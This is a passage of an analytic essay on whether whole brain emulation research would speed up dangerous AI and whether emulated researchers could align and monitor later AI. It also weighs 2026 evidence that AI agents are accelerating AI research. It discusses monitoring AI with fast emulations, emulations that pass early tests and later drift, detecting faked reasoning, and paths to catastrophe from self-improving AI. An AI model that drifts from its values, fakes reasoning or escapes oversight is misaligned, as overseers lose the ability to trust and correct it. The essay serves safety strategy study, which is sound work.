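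He expects a map of a whole brain to reveal little new about the cortex. Any pattern that repeats throughout the cortex shows up in a small sample, and tens of thousands of papers already describe such samples. A map also records the connections at one moment, whereas a learning rule describes how they change. The Steering Subsystem is different because it doesn't repeat. Neuroscientists carefully study about ten of its cell groups a year, so they would need centuries to cover them all. A map would help them decide which groups to study first. If they found the groups behind compassion, AI designers might be able to imitate them.

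Another reason Byrnes wants this work done soon is that mapping the relevant drives could speed up safety work much more than it speeds up AI. In the kind of AI he worries about, the designer specifies what the system should try to achieve and a learning algorithm finds out how. Developers have to solve the learning part to get a powerful AI at all, so someone will eventually solve it. They can build one without working out how to make it kind, and most of them ignore that subject.

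The results of MICrONS, an American intelligence programme, support what he says about the cortex. The programme began in the mid-2010s to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. In April 2025 its scientists released a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. They had also recorded 76,000 of the cells while the mouse watched videos. The programme produced excellent neuroscience, but John Ngai, the BRAIN Initiative's director, still described the benefit to AI as a future one, writing that the work "will likely also inform AI models". However, the fly experiments got some benefit from wiring alone, with no learning rule from the fly, so a snapshot of the wiring can be of some use to AI developers.

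Benson-Tilsen is less worried about connectomics than about other emulation research, but he is still suspicious of it, partly because a map of the whole brain includes the cortex. He adds that many people have promised large gains in safety for a slight acceleration of AI, mostly with bad results, and that their funders couldn't tell in advance which promises to believe. He compares this to shopping for a used car. The lot probably has a good one, but a buyer who can't identify it should go elsewhere. Byrnes thinks this is too strict. He says researchers should require a large benefit before speeding up AI even slightly, but that a large enough benefit can justify it.

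Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether anyone can stop AI. Benson-Tilsen wants to delay AGI for as long as possible and sees little chance of solving alignment soon. Byrnes thinks that permanently preventing AGI would require shutting down basic AI research worldwide, which he considers extremely unlikely. He concludes that somebody will have to solve alignment and will need the data. A map of the Steering Subsystem alone might partly satisfy both of them, though it would leave out many of the connections through which innate drives affect the rest of the brain.

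### A day for $100 million

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder tries to measure the leak and concludes that spending an extra $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The estimate is the product of two fractions:

acceleration in years = F₁ × F₂

F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. F₂ is $100 million divided by the world's annual spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience.

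The number of years until AGI cancels out. If AGI is T years away, neuroscience will supply F₁ × T years' worth of the progress towards it. But the field will spend T annual budgets in that time, so the extra money will account for only F₂/T of the total. Multiplying these gives F₁ × F₂ again.

To estimate F₁, djbinder classifies twenty major innovations in the history of neural networks. Neuroscience directly inspired two of them, the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), a design for processing images. Five others, such as the attention mechanism, are weakly connected to neuroscience and might well have come from engineering or mathematics anyway. The other thirteen, including the transformer and backpropagation, the standard method of training a network, have no connection to neuroscience. djbinder estimates from this that neuroscience contributed at most 20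 per cent over the whole history, about 5 per cent over the last 15 years, and almost nothing over the last five.

Spending gives a rough check on how much neuroscience contributes to AI progress. The world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and development, and $2 billion to $4 billion on computational neuroscience. If neuroscience contributed much more than 2 per cent of AI progress, AI companies would be missing a chance to get more progress for their money by funding more of it. djbinder estimates an average contribution of 3 per cent, but thinks the most likely value is zero.

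For F₂, djbinder defines the relevant neuroscience more narrowly. That research costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so an extra $100 million is 5 to 10 per cent of the total.

| | F₁ | F₂ | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days |

An average speed-up of a few days may reflect a small chance of a much larger one. The high value of F₁ comes from assuming that AI is missing some fundamental principle, that neuroscience has a 20 per cent chance of finding it in any decade, and that the discovery would save five years. At $1.4 billion a year, the field spends $14 billion in a decade, so $100 million buys about 0.7 per cent of its work. The extra money therefore has about a 1 in 700 chance of producing the discovery. This averages out to a speed-up of 2.6 days, although in most cases the money would have no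 effect.

Benson-Tilsen could accept nearly all of this. He is talking about research that makes serious progress towards a human emulation, and $100 million probably wouldn't buy much progress. A programme costing tens of billions of dollars, such as the one Schons describes, could buy far more. Benson-Tilsen would also object to F₂, which treats a dollar spent on emulation as no more likely to help AI than a dollar spent on any other relevant neuroscience. If it were ten times as likely, the central estimate would be about eight days. F₁ is low largely because AI research makes so much progress without neuroscience. If AI development were halted, neuroscience might account for most of the remaining progress.

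djbinder calls a day's acceleration negligible. But djbinder's estimate of the benefit from the same $100 million, a reduction in existential risk of three in a million, is tiny as well. The central estimate of the acceleration is 0.0021 years. If an extra year of preparation for AGI would lower existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.0021 years does more harm than the money does good. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous could easily believe that a year is worth more than that. Both sides of the comparison are guesses, of course, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten.

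### Flourish

The company Flourish is trying to get from the brain what Benson-Tilsen fears emulation research will reveal. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier created Internet Explorer at Microsoft, founded it in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that it raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, and that Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of the money. The idea seems to have come from MICrONS. Simplify's *Flourish AI*, a page on a jobs site, quotes a statement that credits the programme with the concept and says Jacob Vogelstein conceived it. Vogelstein later co-founded Catalio, which invested in Flourish. According to Catalio Capital, his brother Joshua co-founded both Flourish and the Open Connectome Project. Both brothers co-wrote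 the paper on the chess program with the larva's wiring.

Flourish hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm" by studying real neurons, and to build a system called Cortex AI around it. According to SiliconANGLE, its laboratory will have electron microscopes and will focus partly on cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many researchers believe are important in processing information. The company expects a breakthrough within five years. In the meantime, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices and is working on training models with less data. It advertises lower energy use, and Tech Times gives a target of 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop uses.

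If it worked, such a system would be harder to control than an emulation. Governments could limit emulations by watching large data centres, but they could not watch every laptop that could run this system. A model that keeps learning after release could also change in ways its safety tests didn't cover.

No such system exists yet. Tech Times points out that Flourish has not shown anything that matches its ambitions, and that the brain may not have a single core algorithm to find. Engineers have also worked on brain-inspired chips for years without displacing ordinary ones. The chess result comes from the wiring of a larva and has little to do with how a human cortex learns. Investors have paid $500 million for a chance of success, which is evidence that developers would use a good idea from the brain if they had one, but not that they will get one.

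Emulation research may add little to what Flourish could find anyway. djbinder puts current spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so Flourish has raised more than the field is likely to spend in a decade at that rate. It can buy its own microscopes and study its own samples of cortex. Much of the extra cost of emulation comes from covering an entire brain, which Flourish doesn't need to do if Byrnes is right that the cortex is fairly uniform.

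Emulation research and AI research overlap most in the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. An emulation can't work properly without these rules, and a company that wants a continuously learning AI has an obvious use for them. A public database of measurements of these changes would probably help Flourish more than a complete map of a mouse brain. A funder who wanted to help emulation with as little risk as possible would therefore pay for whole-brain scanning first and leave the learning rules until later. But djbinder expects working out those rules to be the slowest part of making an emulation, so this order would also do the least to speed up emulation.

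Benson-Tilsen doesn't think Flourish's existence justifies other groups' emulation research, since a second group could still find what the first had missed. But he allows that if Flourish or a similar company had already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms, an emulation project would have little left to reveal. It might then make sense to race to finish a human emulation before anyone used those algorithms to build a dangerous AI. By djbinder's estimates, even a project with an AGI's help would need about a year.

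## Whether AI built by emulations would be safer than AI built by people

Suppose somebody wins that race, and well-meaning copies of a human emulation set out to build de novo AI. On djbinder's schedule, AGI would already exist by then, but the new AI could be far more capable. It could still kill everyone, because good intentions don't solve alignment and an emulated computer scientist starts with the same methods as her living colleagues.

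She would have more time to find better ones, though people disagree about how much that would help. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a 2023 forum dialogue in which Sandberg, the alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart and others discuss a plan by David Dalrymple (davidad) to emulate researchers and run them faster. One reader thought that a community of ordinary alignment researchers could probably solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that they would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone when the hundred years were up. A third asked whether the researchers really had to build AGI at that point. If they could keep waiting, critics would have much more time to find the flaws in a wrong answer.

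The pessimist's guess is more convincing if alignment methods fail late. At the 2019 Carboncopies Foundation workshop that Wiley summarises, Sandberg described the worst case as an AI that works reasonably well until some turning point, then suddenly becomes dangerous in a way nobody can avoid. He wanted people to encounter the dangers earlier, while AI was still manageable. Fast researchers can learn from each failure if failures appear early and in mild forms. Otherwise they have only theory to go on, and they could spend a very long time improving a theory that is wrong.

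### A four-year lead

Salamon and Shulman illustrate the value of extra time with the nuclear arms race, in which the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If an emulation project had the same lead and enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

The figure shrinks in proportion to the speed and to the lead:

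| Speed | Four-year lead | One-year lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 100 times | 400 years | 100 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 times | 4,000 years | 1,000 years | 250 years |

djbinder estimates that early emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed, which would reduce the 4,000 years to 20. That would still be useful, but it is about half a career. Fifty emulations would together supply 1,000 researcher-years during the lead, but none of them could follow a line of thought for more than 20 years.

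Even if the emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, a four-year lead would give them only four years to run experiments. If the longest training runs took three months each, they could do only sixteen in a row. They would have centuries to think about each result, which might make them very good at planning experiments, but they would have few chances to find out that a method doesn't work.

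A lead in emulation also protects the leader only until someone else can build dangerous AI by any means. Suppose rivals are four years from having emulations, but their living researchers and existing AI systems are two years from building dangerous AI without emulations. The leader then has two years. If the rivals instead get emulations after one year, the leader's advantage lasts one year, and then the rivals' capability research speeds up too.

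*Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom thinks emulations would extend the lead of whichever group was ahead in making them, perhaps enough for it to develop AI with little disturbance from others. This, like Dai's hope for a dominant group, is much less plausible if the group's rivals already have AGI.

A workshop in Oxford in May 2023 reconsidered the strategy because many people now expected AGI sooner. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the strategy is viable only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly, and rushing doesn't create other risks or ethical problems. The first two conditions are hard to meet together. As AGI gets closer, people want help from emulations more but have less time to make them.

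The leader also has to get others to adopt its results. A sceptical reader of the 2023 dialogue pointed out that not building strong AGI is already a safety strategy that would be completely effective if everyone followed it. Since not everyone will, the reader saw little reason to expect everyone to follow the emulations' advice. This advice might be easier to accept than a ban, especially if it let developers build what they wanted at little extra cost. If it doubled the cost of training, some developers would probably ignore it.

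### More thinking and less brute force

Nesov objected that relying on emulations would speed up research on dangerous AI as much as research on aligned AI, leaving the odds the same. But emulations would speed up thinking much more than they would speed up computers, and the two kinds of research may need thinking and computing power in different proportions.

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon argues that fast emulations would have far more thinking per unit of computing power than living researchers do, so they would tend to replace brute-force computing with deep theoretical understanding. In the 2011 talk, she explained this with Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. An emulation that runs twice as fast on a computer twice as fast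 gets no more calculations per subjective hour than before. From the emulation's point of view, computers have stopped improving, and it has more time to keep track of the AI programs it is experimenting with.

Bostrom gives AIXI as an extreme example of what brute force could do. AIXI is a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent that would work if anyone had enough computing power to run it. As best he can tell, it would destroy the world. Nobody can build it, because it needs a physically impossible amount of computing power. In general, researchers with less computing power have to understand more to build AI.

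Amdahl's law, in which only the thinking speeds up and the waiting stays the same, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that at the ordinary pace people would build dangerous AI in 20 years and would need 30 to learn how to align it. Now suppose that emulations take over both kinds of research:

| | Human speed | 5 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI, 70% thinking | 20 years | 8.8 years | 6.1 years |
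| Alignment, 70% thinking | 30 years | 13.2 years | 9.2 years |
| Alignment, 95% thinking | 30 years | 7.2 years | 1.8 years |

If both kinds of research are 70 per cent thinking, Nesov is right that the dangerous AI still comes first. If alignment is 95 per cent thinking and building dangerous AI is still 70 per cent, alignment comes first, by more than a year and a half at five times human speed and by more than four years at a hundred times. This requires no lead over rivals, who have emulations too. But if building dangerous AI is 95 per cent thinking and alignment only 70 per cent, then at a hundred times human speed the dangerous AI arrives in just over a year and alignment eight years later.

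Salamon's argument was stronger in 2011, when the safety research at her institute was largely mathematics and philosophy. Much alignment research now consists of training models, testing them for bad behaviour and changing the training, so its speed is limited by the available computers, like that of other AI research. Capability research also has a theoretical side, and an emulation who thought for fifty subjective years might find a much better learning algorithm before she found a way to make it safe. Sandberg warned at the 2019 workshop that even if someone could show that developing AGI was better than not developing it, this would not show that safe AGI was easier to develop than dangerous AGI.

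Another difficulty is that a world that can run emulations has a lot of hardware. The 50 emulations in djbinder's example would use 1 per cent of the AI chips expected by the end of 2027, leaving the other 99 per cent for brute force. Bostrom's list of the dangers of more hardware, in *Superintelligence 27*, also includes giving small projects, which are less likely to care about safety, a better chance. Emulations would change the ratio of thinking to computing much only if they took up most of the world's computers, or if somebody restricted the use of the rest.

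### Watching the new AI

Salamon also expected fast emulations to be better at monitoring later, less human-like AI. For each second that an AI acts, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed has nearly 17 minutes to think about what the AI did. The emulation can also copy itself, so that one copy checks the AI's code while another reads its messages.

The forum post *Digital people could make AI safer* builds on this to argue for having a person approve an AI's decisions. It predicts that emulations would be much cheaper to consult than living people, so developers could afford to ask them more often. The post also argues that a society with emulated criminals and spies would learn to police its computers before more powerful AI arrived. It adds that people might invest less in AI if emulations could already do many of the same jobs. But it acknowledges that an economy with many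 emulations would grow much faster, so even a smaller share of it could pay for more AI research.

The prediction about cost doesn't fit djbinder's figures, which put an hour of an early emulation's work at $8,000 or more, about forty times the cost of a senior professional's. Suppose an AI system writes 100 words a second. A person reads about four words a second, so an emulation running at five times human speed reads about 20. Five emulations, running on 100,000 chips, would be needed to keep up with one copy of the AI system, which might run on 8 to 16 chips. In practice the developer would use another AI to pick out the suspicious parts for an emulation to read, but living people can read those parts too. Emulations would have to be much cheaper, and preferably faster, to supervise AI constantly.

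Bostrom has a more general reason to expect a safer second transition. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, the arrival of de novo AI should be less explosive if the world already contains many fast emulations, and an AI is probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. For example, an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a living person is only ten times as fast as an emulation at Hanson's thousandfold speed, but 2,000 times as fast as an emulation at five times human speed.

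Emulations could also be more intelligent than people. Bostrom thinks it would be good on balance for more intelligent people to oversee the arrival of superintelligence, even though they would also bring it about sooner, and more intelligent emulations would offer some of the same benefit. Tallinn was sceptical at the 2019 workshop that emulation could help people keep up with AI, and compared it to trying to help horses compete with cars. Eth accepts part of this, because the design of the human brain limits what an emulation can become but not what de novo AI can become. Emulations may therefore be able to control the first slightly superhuman systems but lose control of later ones, unless they use the first ones to prepare.

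The new AI is as far ahead of living people as it would have been without emulations, and people depend on the emulations to use their abilities on everyone's behalf.

### Whether emulations would arrive gradually

If emulations arrived gradually, people would have time to set up laws and institutions before the second transition. Bostrom lists a slower transition as a possible benefit of emulation but isn't convinced by it. The transition might be slower because emulations needed so much computing power that little spare hardware was available when they arrived, or because they were only faster and more numerous than people, not much more intelligent, but neither is certain. *Superintelligence 27* adds that emulation might arrive more abruptly than AI, because an emulation may be unable to do any job until it is finished, at which point it can do nearly all of them.

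Eth is more confident that the transition to emulations would be slow. Because the brain is so hard to redesign, people would probably have time to stop an emulation that turned out to be dangerous. The high cost of early emulations makes this more plausible. If there were enough chips for dozens of emulations but no way to get enough for millions, emulations could not suddenly take over the economy.

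Bostrom thinks even a slow transition, which gives people more time to control what happens, has a drawback: several groups are more likely to have emulations before any one of them dominates, and they could then race to build de novo AI.

### Choosing the builders

Eth argues for developing emulation first largely because of who would then build de novo AI. Aligning an AI means stating values such as fairness or happiness in a form the AI can use, or finding a way for it to learn them. Eth calls this "a Herculean task" and would like the most capable and ethical people available to work on it at high speed.

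People would have some control over who was emulated. Eth expects that, given the stakes, more people would want to emulate somebody much more ethical than themselves than somebody much less ethical, especially while the technology was new and publicly debated. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen candidates for antisocial tendencies. Salamon argues that because people already know a lot about human psychology, they could choose candidates in advance and design institutions whose rules gave emulations good reasons to behave well, which they can't do for a kind of mind that doesn't exist yet. In the 2011 talk she added that emulations might take a longer view because they could be immortal, and that having lived through one radical change might make them take the next one seriously.

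Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives some further reason for optimism. As Eth reads it, most emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and there is weaker evidence that they would be more trustworthy, better at coordinating and more concerned with preparing for disasters. But Hanson gets these traits by assuming that employers select emulations for profit. Eth admits that this selection could outweigh any preference for ethical people, and that firms competing this hard might treat safety measures in AI development as a luxury.

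Eth also suggests that emulations could help teach an AI human values. One method is to have the AI observe people and be corrected by them, and fast emulations could supply more corrections. However, fifty emulations at five times human speed would supply about as many corrections as 250 people, who would cost a company far less to hire. Another method is to connect an AI to a person's brain so that the person's feelings guide it, which should be easier if the brain is already software. A group of emulations from many cultures might also work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought about it longer. Yudkowsky calls this "coherent extrapolated volition" and has proposed it as a goal for AI.

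Finally, Eth argues that if such a capable team of emulations could not build safe de novo AI, living people would be even less likely to manage it. If the emulations really are better researchers, they would probably be more able to build it safely, but the danger also depends on how soon they try. Eth's conclusion is most convincing if the emulations are fast and free to wait, and if alignment depends mainly on thinking. If competition forces them to build as soon as they can, their ability may just get them to the dangerous stage earlier.

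Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AGI conference series, said at the 2019 workshop that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineers should design it directly. He was also worried about the purposes of existing AI, which he summed up as selling, spying and killing. According to Wiley, he feared that AGI might turn out badly if it grew out of such systems, and he wanted democratic control of AI. Wiley thought this would be unsafe because crowds too easily become mobs. Emulations wouldn't remove Goertzel's worry if the same companies and armies employed them. If an emulated engineer builds exactly the weapon she was asked for, she has solved a version of the alignment problem, but the weapon may still endanger other people.

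Eth adds the condition that speeding up emulation must not make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. He draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it first gets less safe, because it becomes messier and harder to align. It gets safer again only when it is so close to a particular human brain that it also has human values. On this curve, brain-inspired AI is the least safe, de novo AI is safer, and a faithful emulation is the safest.

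### When the copy is not quite the person

Bostrom questions the claim that emulations would inherit human values. Copying a person's values may take a more accurate emulation than copying her ability to do a job, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might be useful enough to employ even if it didn't share her values. He also doubts that human nature is a good model to copy, since people are often not very nice.

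Eth is less worried about small errors, because brains cope well with minor damage. That is reassuring if the errors stay small, but djbinder's concern was that slight mistakes in the rules for learning would change a person gradually. An emulation with such mistakes might pass every test in her first week but, ten subjective years later, misjudge whether an AI was safe to run.

In the 2023 dialogue, Sandberg distinguished human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look and behave much like people but work differently. He thought researchers could tell them apart with experiments that test whether an emulation responds for the same reasons a biological brain would. He expected practice at detecting faked reasoning in language models to help.

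Dalrymple was more pessimistic about his own plan than many of his readers were. He wrote that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Another participant imagined emulating a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad as she walked into the exam, and guessed that the emulation would do about as well as the original even if its synapses never changed. A reader replied that most of the learning had happened during months of practice, and that the emulation would never get good at anything new. Alignment is an unsolved problem, so working on it is more like the months of practice than the exam.

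Such emulations could still help if researchers can divide hard problems into pieces so small that nobody has to remember more than one, an idea called factored cognition. Dalrymple was very unsure that this is possible. He also doubted that emulations would save the world even if their memories worked, which was partly why he wasn't pursuing the plan.

The environment might change an emulation even if the copy was perfect. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* thought that emulations could be less trustworthy than living people at first, because of errors and unfamiliar surroundings. The author replied that they would still be much closer to human values than an AI that had none by default. That is a good reason to prefer a strained emulation to an unaligned AI, but not to a healthy living researcher.

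Careful testing would help. Salamon and Shulman imagine a project that repeatedly starts an emulation from the same saved state, observes how she behaves in different situations, and then gives her a narrow role in which her behaviour is predictable. They compare this to Foucault's Panopticon, a prison in which inmates can never tell whether someone is watching, and concede that moral objections might prevent it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be very difficult to avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI systems that deserve moral consideration. Emulations seem to deserve such consideration more clearly than any other AI. The philosopher Robert Long told the 2023 workshop that they are an easy case because they are so similar to humans. A project that gave an emulation this consideration would need her consent to many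 of its tests, and she could refuse.

Testing would also use up some of the lead. Suppose a project four years ahead of its rivals spends two of those years making sure that its emulations can learn, stay sane and keep their values. The remaining two years would give it 2,000 subjective years for work on alignment if the emulations run at a thousand times human speed, but only ten if they run at five times human speed. If the tests reveal a fault that takes another two years to fix, the project would have no lead left for that work.

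## What present AI systems show about AI building its successors

These arguments can't be tested on emulations, because none exist. But companies now use their language models to develop the next ones. These models are human-like in some respects, although they weren't copied from a brain, so they offer a partial test of the claim that a fairly harmless mind can still help build something more dangerous.

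Present AI systems resemble people mainly because they learned from what people wrote. They use the same programming languages as their human colleagues, read the same papers and propose similar experiments. They also share some advantages with emulations, since a company can run as many copies as it has chips for and delete them when a job is done. Developers often set a model up as an *agent*, which carries out a whole task by running programs and reading the results. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, according to the company's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

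The differences between present AI systems and humans are just as important. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours but doesn't seem to plan its time accordingly. They also cite a test in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and were no better at it after 30 attempts. Most people would have learned something from that much practice, though an emulation with fixed synapses might not have. A trained model may also lack the innate drives behind human kindness, even if it sounds kind.

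Evidence about how much researchers that run as software can speed up AI development, and about how companies use them, should apply fairly well to emulations. Evidence of present AI systems' poor judgement applies badly, because a faithful copy of a good scientist would have that scientist's judgement. Evidence about safety applies worst, because a language model's behaviour depends on how its developers trained it, while an emulation's would depend on whom its developers copied and how accurately.

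### What agents can finish unaided

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with estimates of how often agents finish such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

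| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the agents may have improved less than the table suggests. Success also varies with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

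A task in the second row is about as long as two tasks in the first. If agents succeeded or failed at each half independently, they would finish only 21 per cent of the longer tasks (0.46 × 0.46). They finish 35 per cent, which suggests that they recover from some mistakes, or that researchers keep the least suitable long tasks for themselves. Doubling the length therefore cuts the success rate by about a quarter. If every further doubling did the same, agents would finish roughly one month-long project in ten. Two numbers are a weak basis for that extrapolation, but it illustrates how an agent could be very useful for an afternoon and still fail at most projects that would take a person a month.

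Agents also get a lot of human help. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of more than sixty AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of that output. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

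Even so, in a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep their agents. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. By djbinder's lowest estimate, that would pay for about 18 minutes of an emulation's work.

### A test of open-ended research

AI agents can sometimes beat human experts at research tasks that have a score. Kirgis and colleagues mention an evaluation in which agents searched through many ways of training a small language model and did better than the people they were compared with. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents would handle a question that has no score.

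Their own experiment used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an AI agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of AI use, money for computing and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded its work as if they were reviewing for the conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1.

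The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering without technical help, except for one bug that the team had to fix. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

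The agents went wrong when those hypotheses failed. An agent would test its most ambitious idea on a small, artificial set of examples, get a poor result and drop the idea for good. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the same faults in the agents' drafts as the human experts did, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. The agent that failed to build a detector wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

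It is a very small experiment, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team are also well known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Still, they repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and got much the same failures. (That agent did manage to spend the whole $3,000, in just over two days.)

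### How both kinds of result can be true

OpenAI measured tasks that take hours, that a researcher had already chosen, and that mostly have a clear outcome. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question that had taken people months and had no score to improve. Agents seem to do worse as tasks get longer and results get harder to check, which fits both findings.

Agents can therefore speed up AI research a great deal even if they cannot do a whole research project. A researcher who knows what to test supplies the judgement that the agents lacked in the Princeton-led experiment, and an agent can do most of the remaining work, such as writing the code, starting the run and monitoring it overnight.

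It also matters how much of AI progress depends on original ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving a known score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, says that AI methods have become more efficient largely through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. If so, agents may already be good at much of the work that advances AI.

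The evidence of these failures may also be going out of date. The agents' success rate on short tasks at OpenAI doubled in seven months, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further experiments with newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

An emulated scientist would be slow and very expensive compared with an agent, but could tell when an approach was hopeless and try another. That makes djbinder's comparison between one emulation and 200 copies of an AI model less one-sided than it looked. If good judgement became the scarcest thing in AI research, a few fast emulations directing thousands of agents might be worth their cost, but only until the agents acquired good judgement too.

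### How much faster AI development has become

The best available measurement of the overall effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports their findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

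METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of a standard index of AI ability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the 1.9 estimate is right, that would mean AI help alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

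A doubling may sound modest beside the speedups people have imagined for emulations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers themselves must have sped up far more than that. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) The argument has three steps:

1. AI improves partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they find better methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gets 1.5 times better for the money each year, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and methods become 3 times more efficient. Together that is about elevenfold a year. AI help mainly affects the methods. To double the overall pace, from one factor of ten a year to two, methods have to become about 27 times more efficient each year, which is three years' ordinary progress in one. Cotra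 uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months of it, the increase in labour may now have to be about tenfold.

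Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold, though people are not always good judges of this. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Cotra compares the tenfold figure to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. An emulation running at ten times human speed would experience time this way, but djbinder doubts that early emulations could run at more than five times human speed. If both are right, ordinary researchers with AI help already get more of a speedup than the first emulations would. Cotra's first two steps can also be used to estimate that a company that replaced all its researchers with emulations running at five times human speed would develop AI about 1.6 times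 as fast. At Hanson's thousandfold speed, the company would develop AI about 15 times as fast, before allowing for easy discoveries running out.

### From faster research to catastrophe

An AI can bring more powerful AI closer without being a serious threat itself, and this part of the argument is no longer hypothetical. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it also thought those models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

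It is much less clear whether this leads quickly to catastrophe. If research stays twice as fast, ten years of ordinary progress takes five years. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year, the same progress takes a little over two years. Cotra thinks a reasonable default is for better AI to keep speeding up research more and more, and says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that AI improving itself this soon would probably kill everyone, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit an obstacle (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

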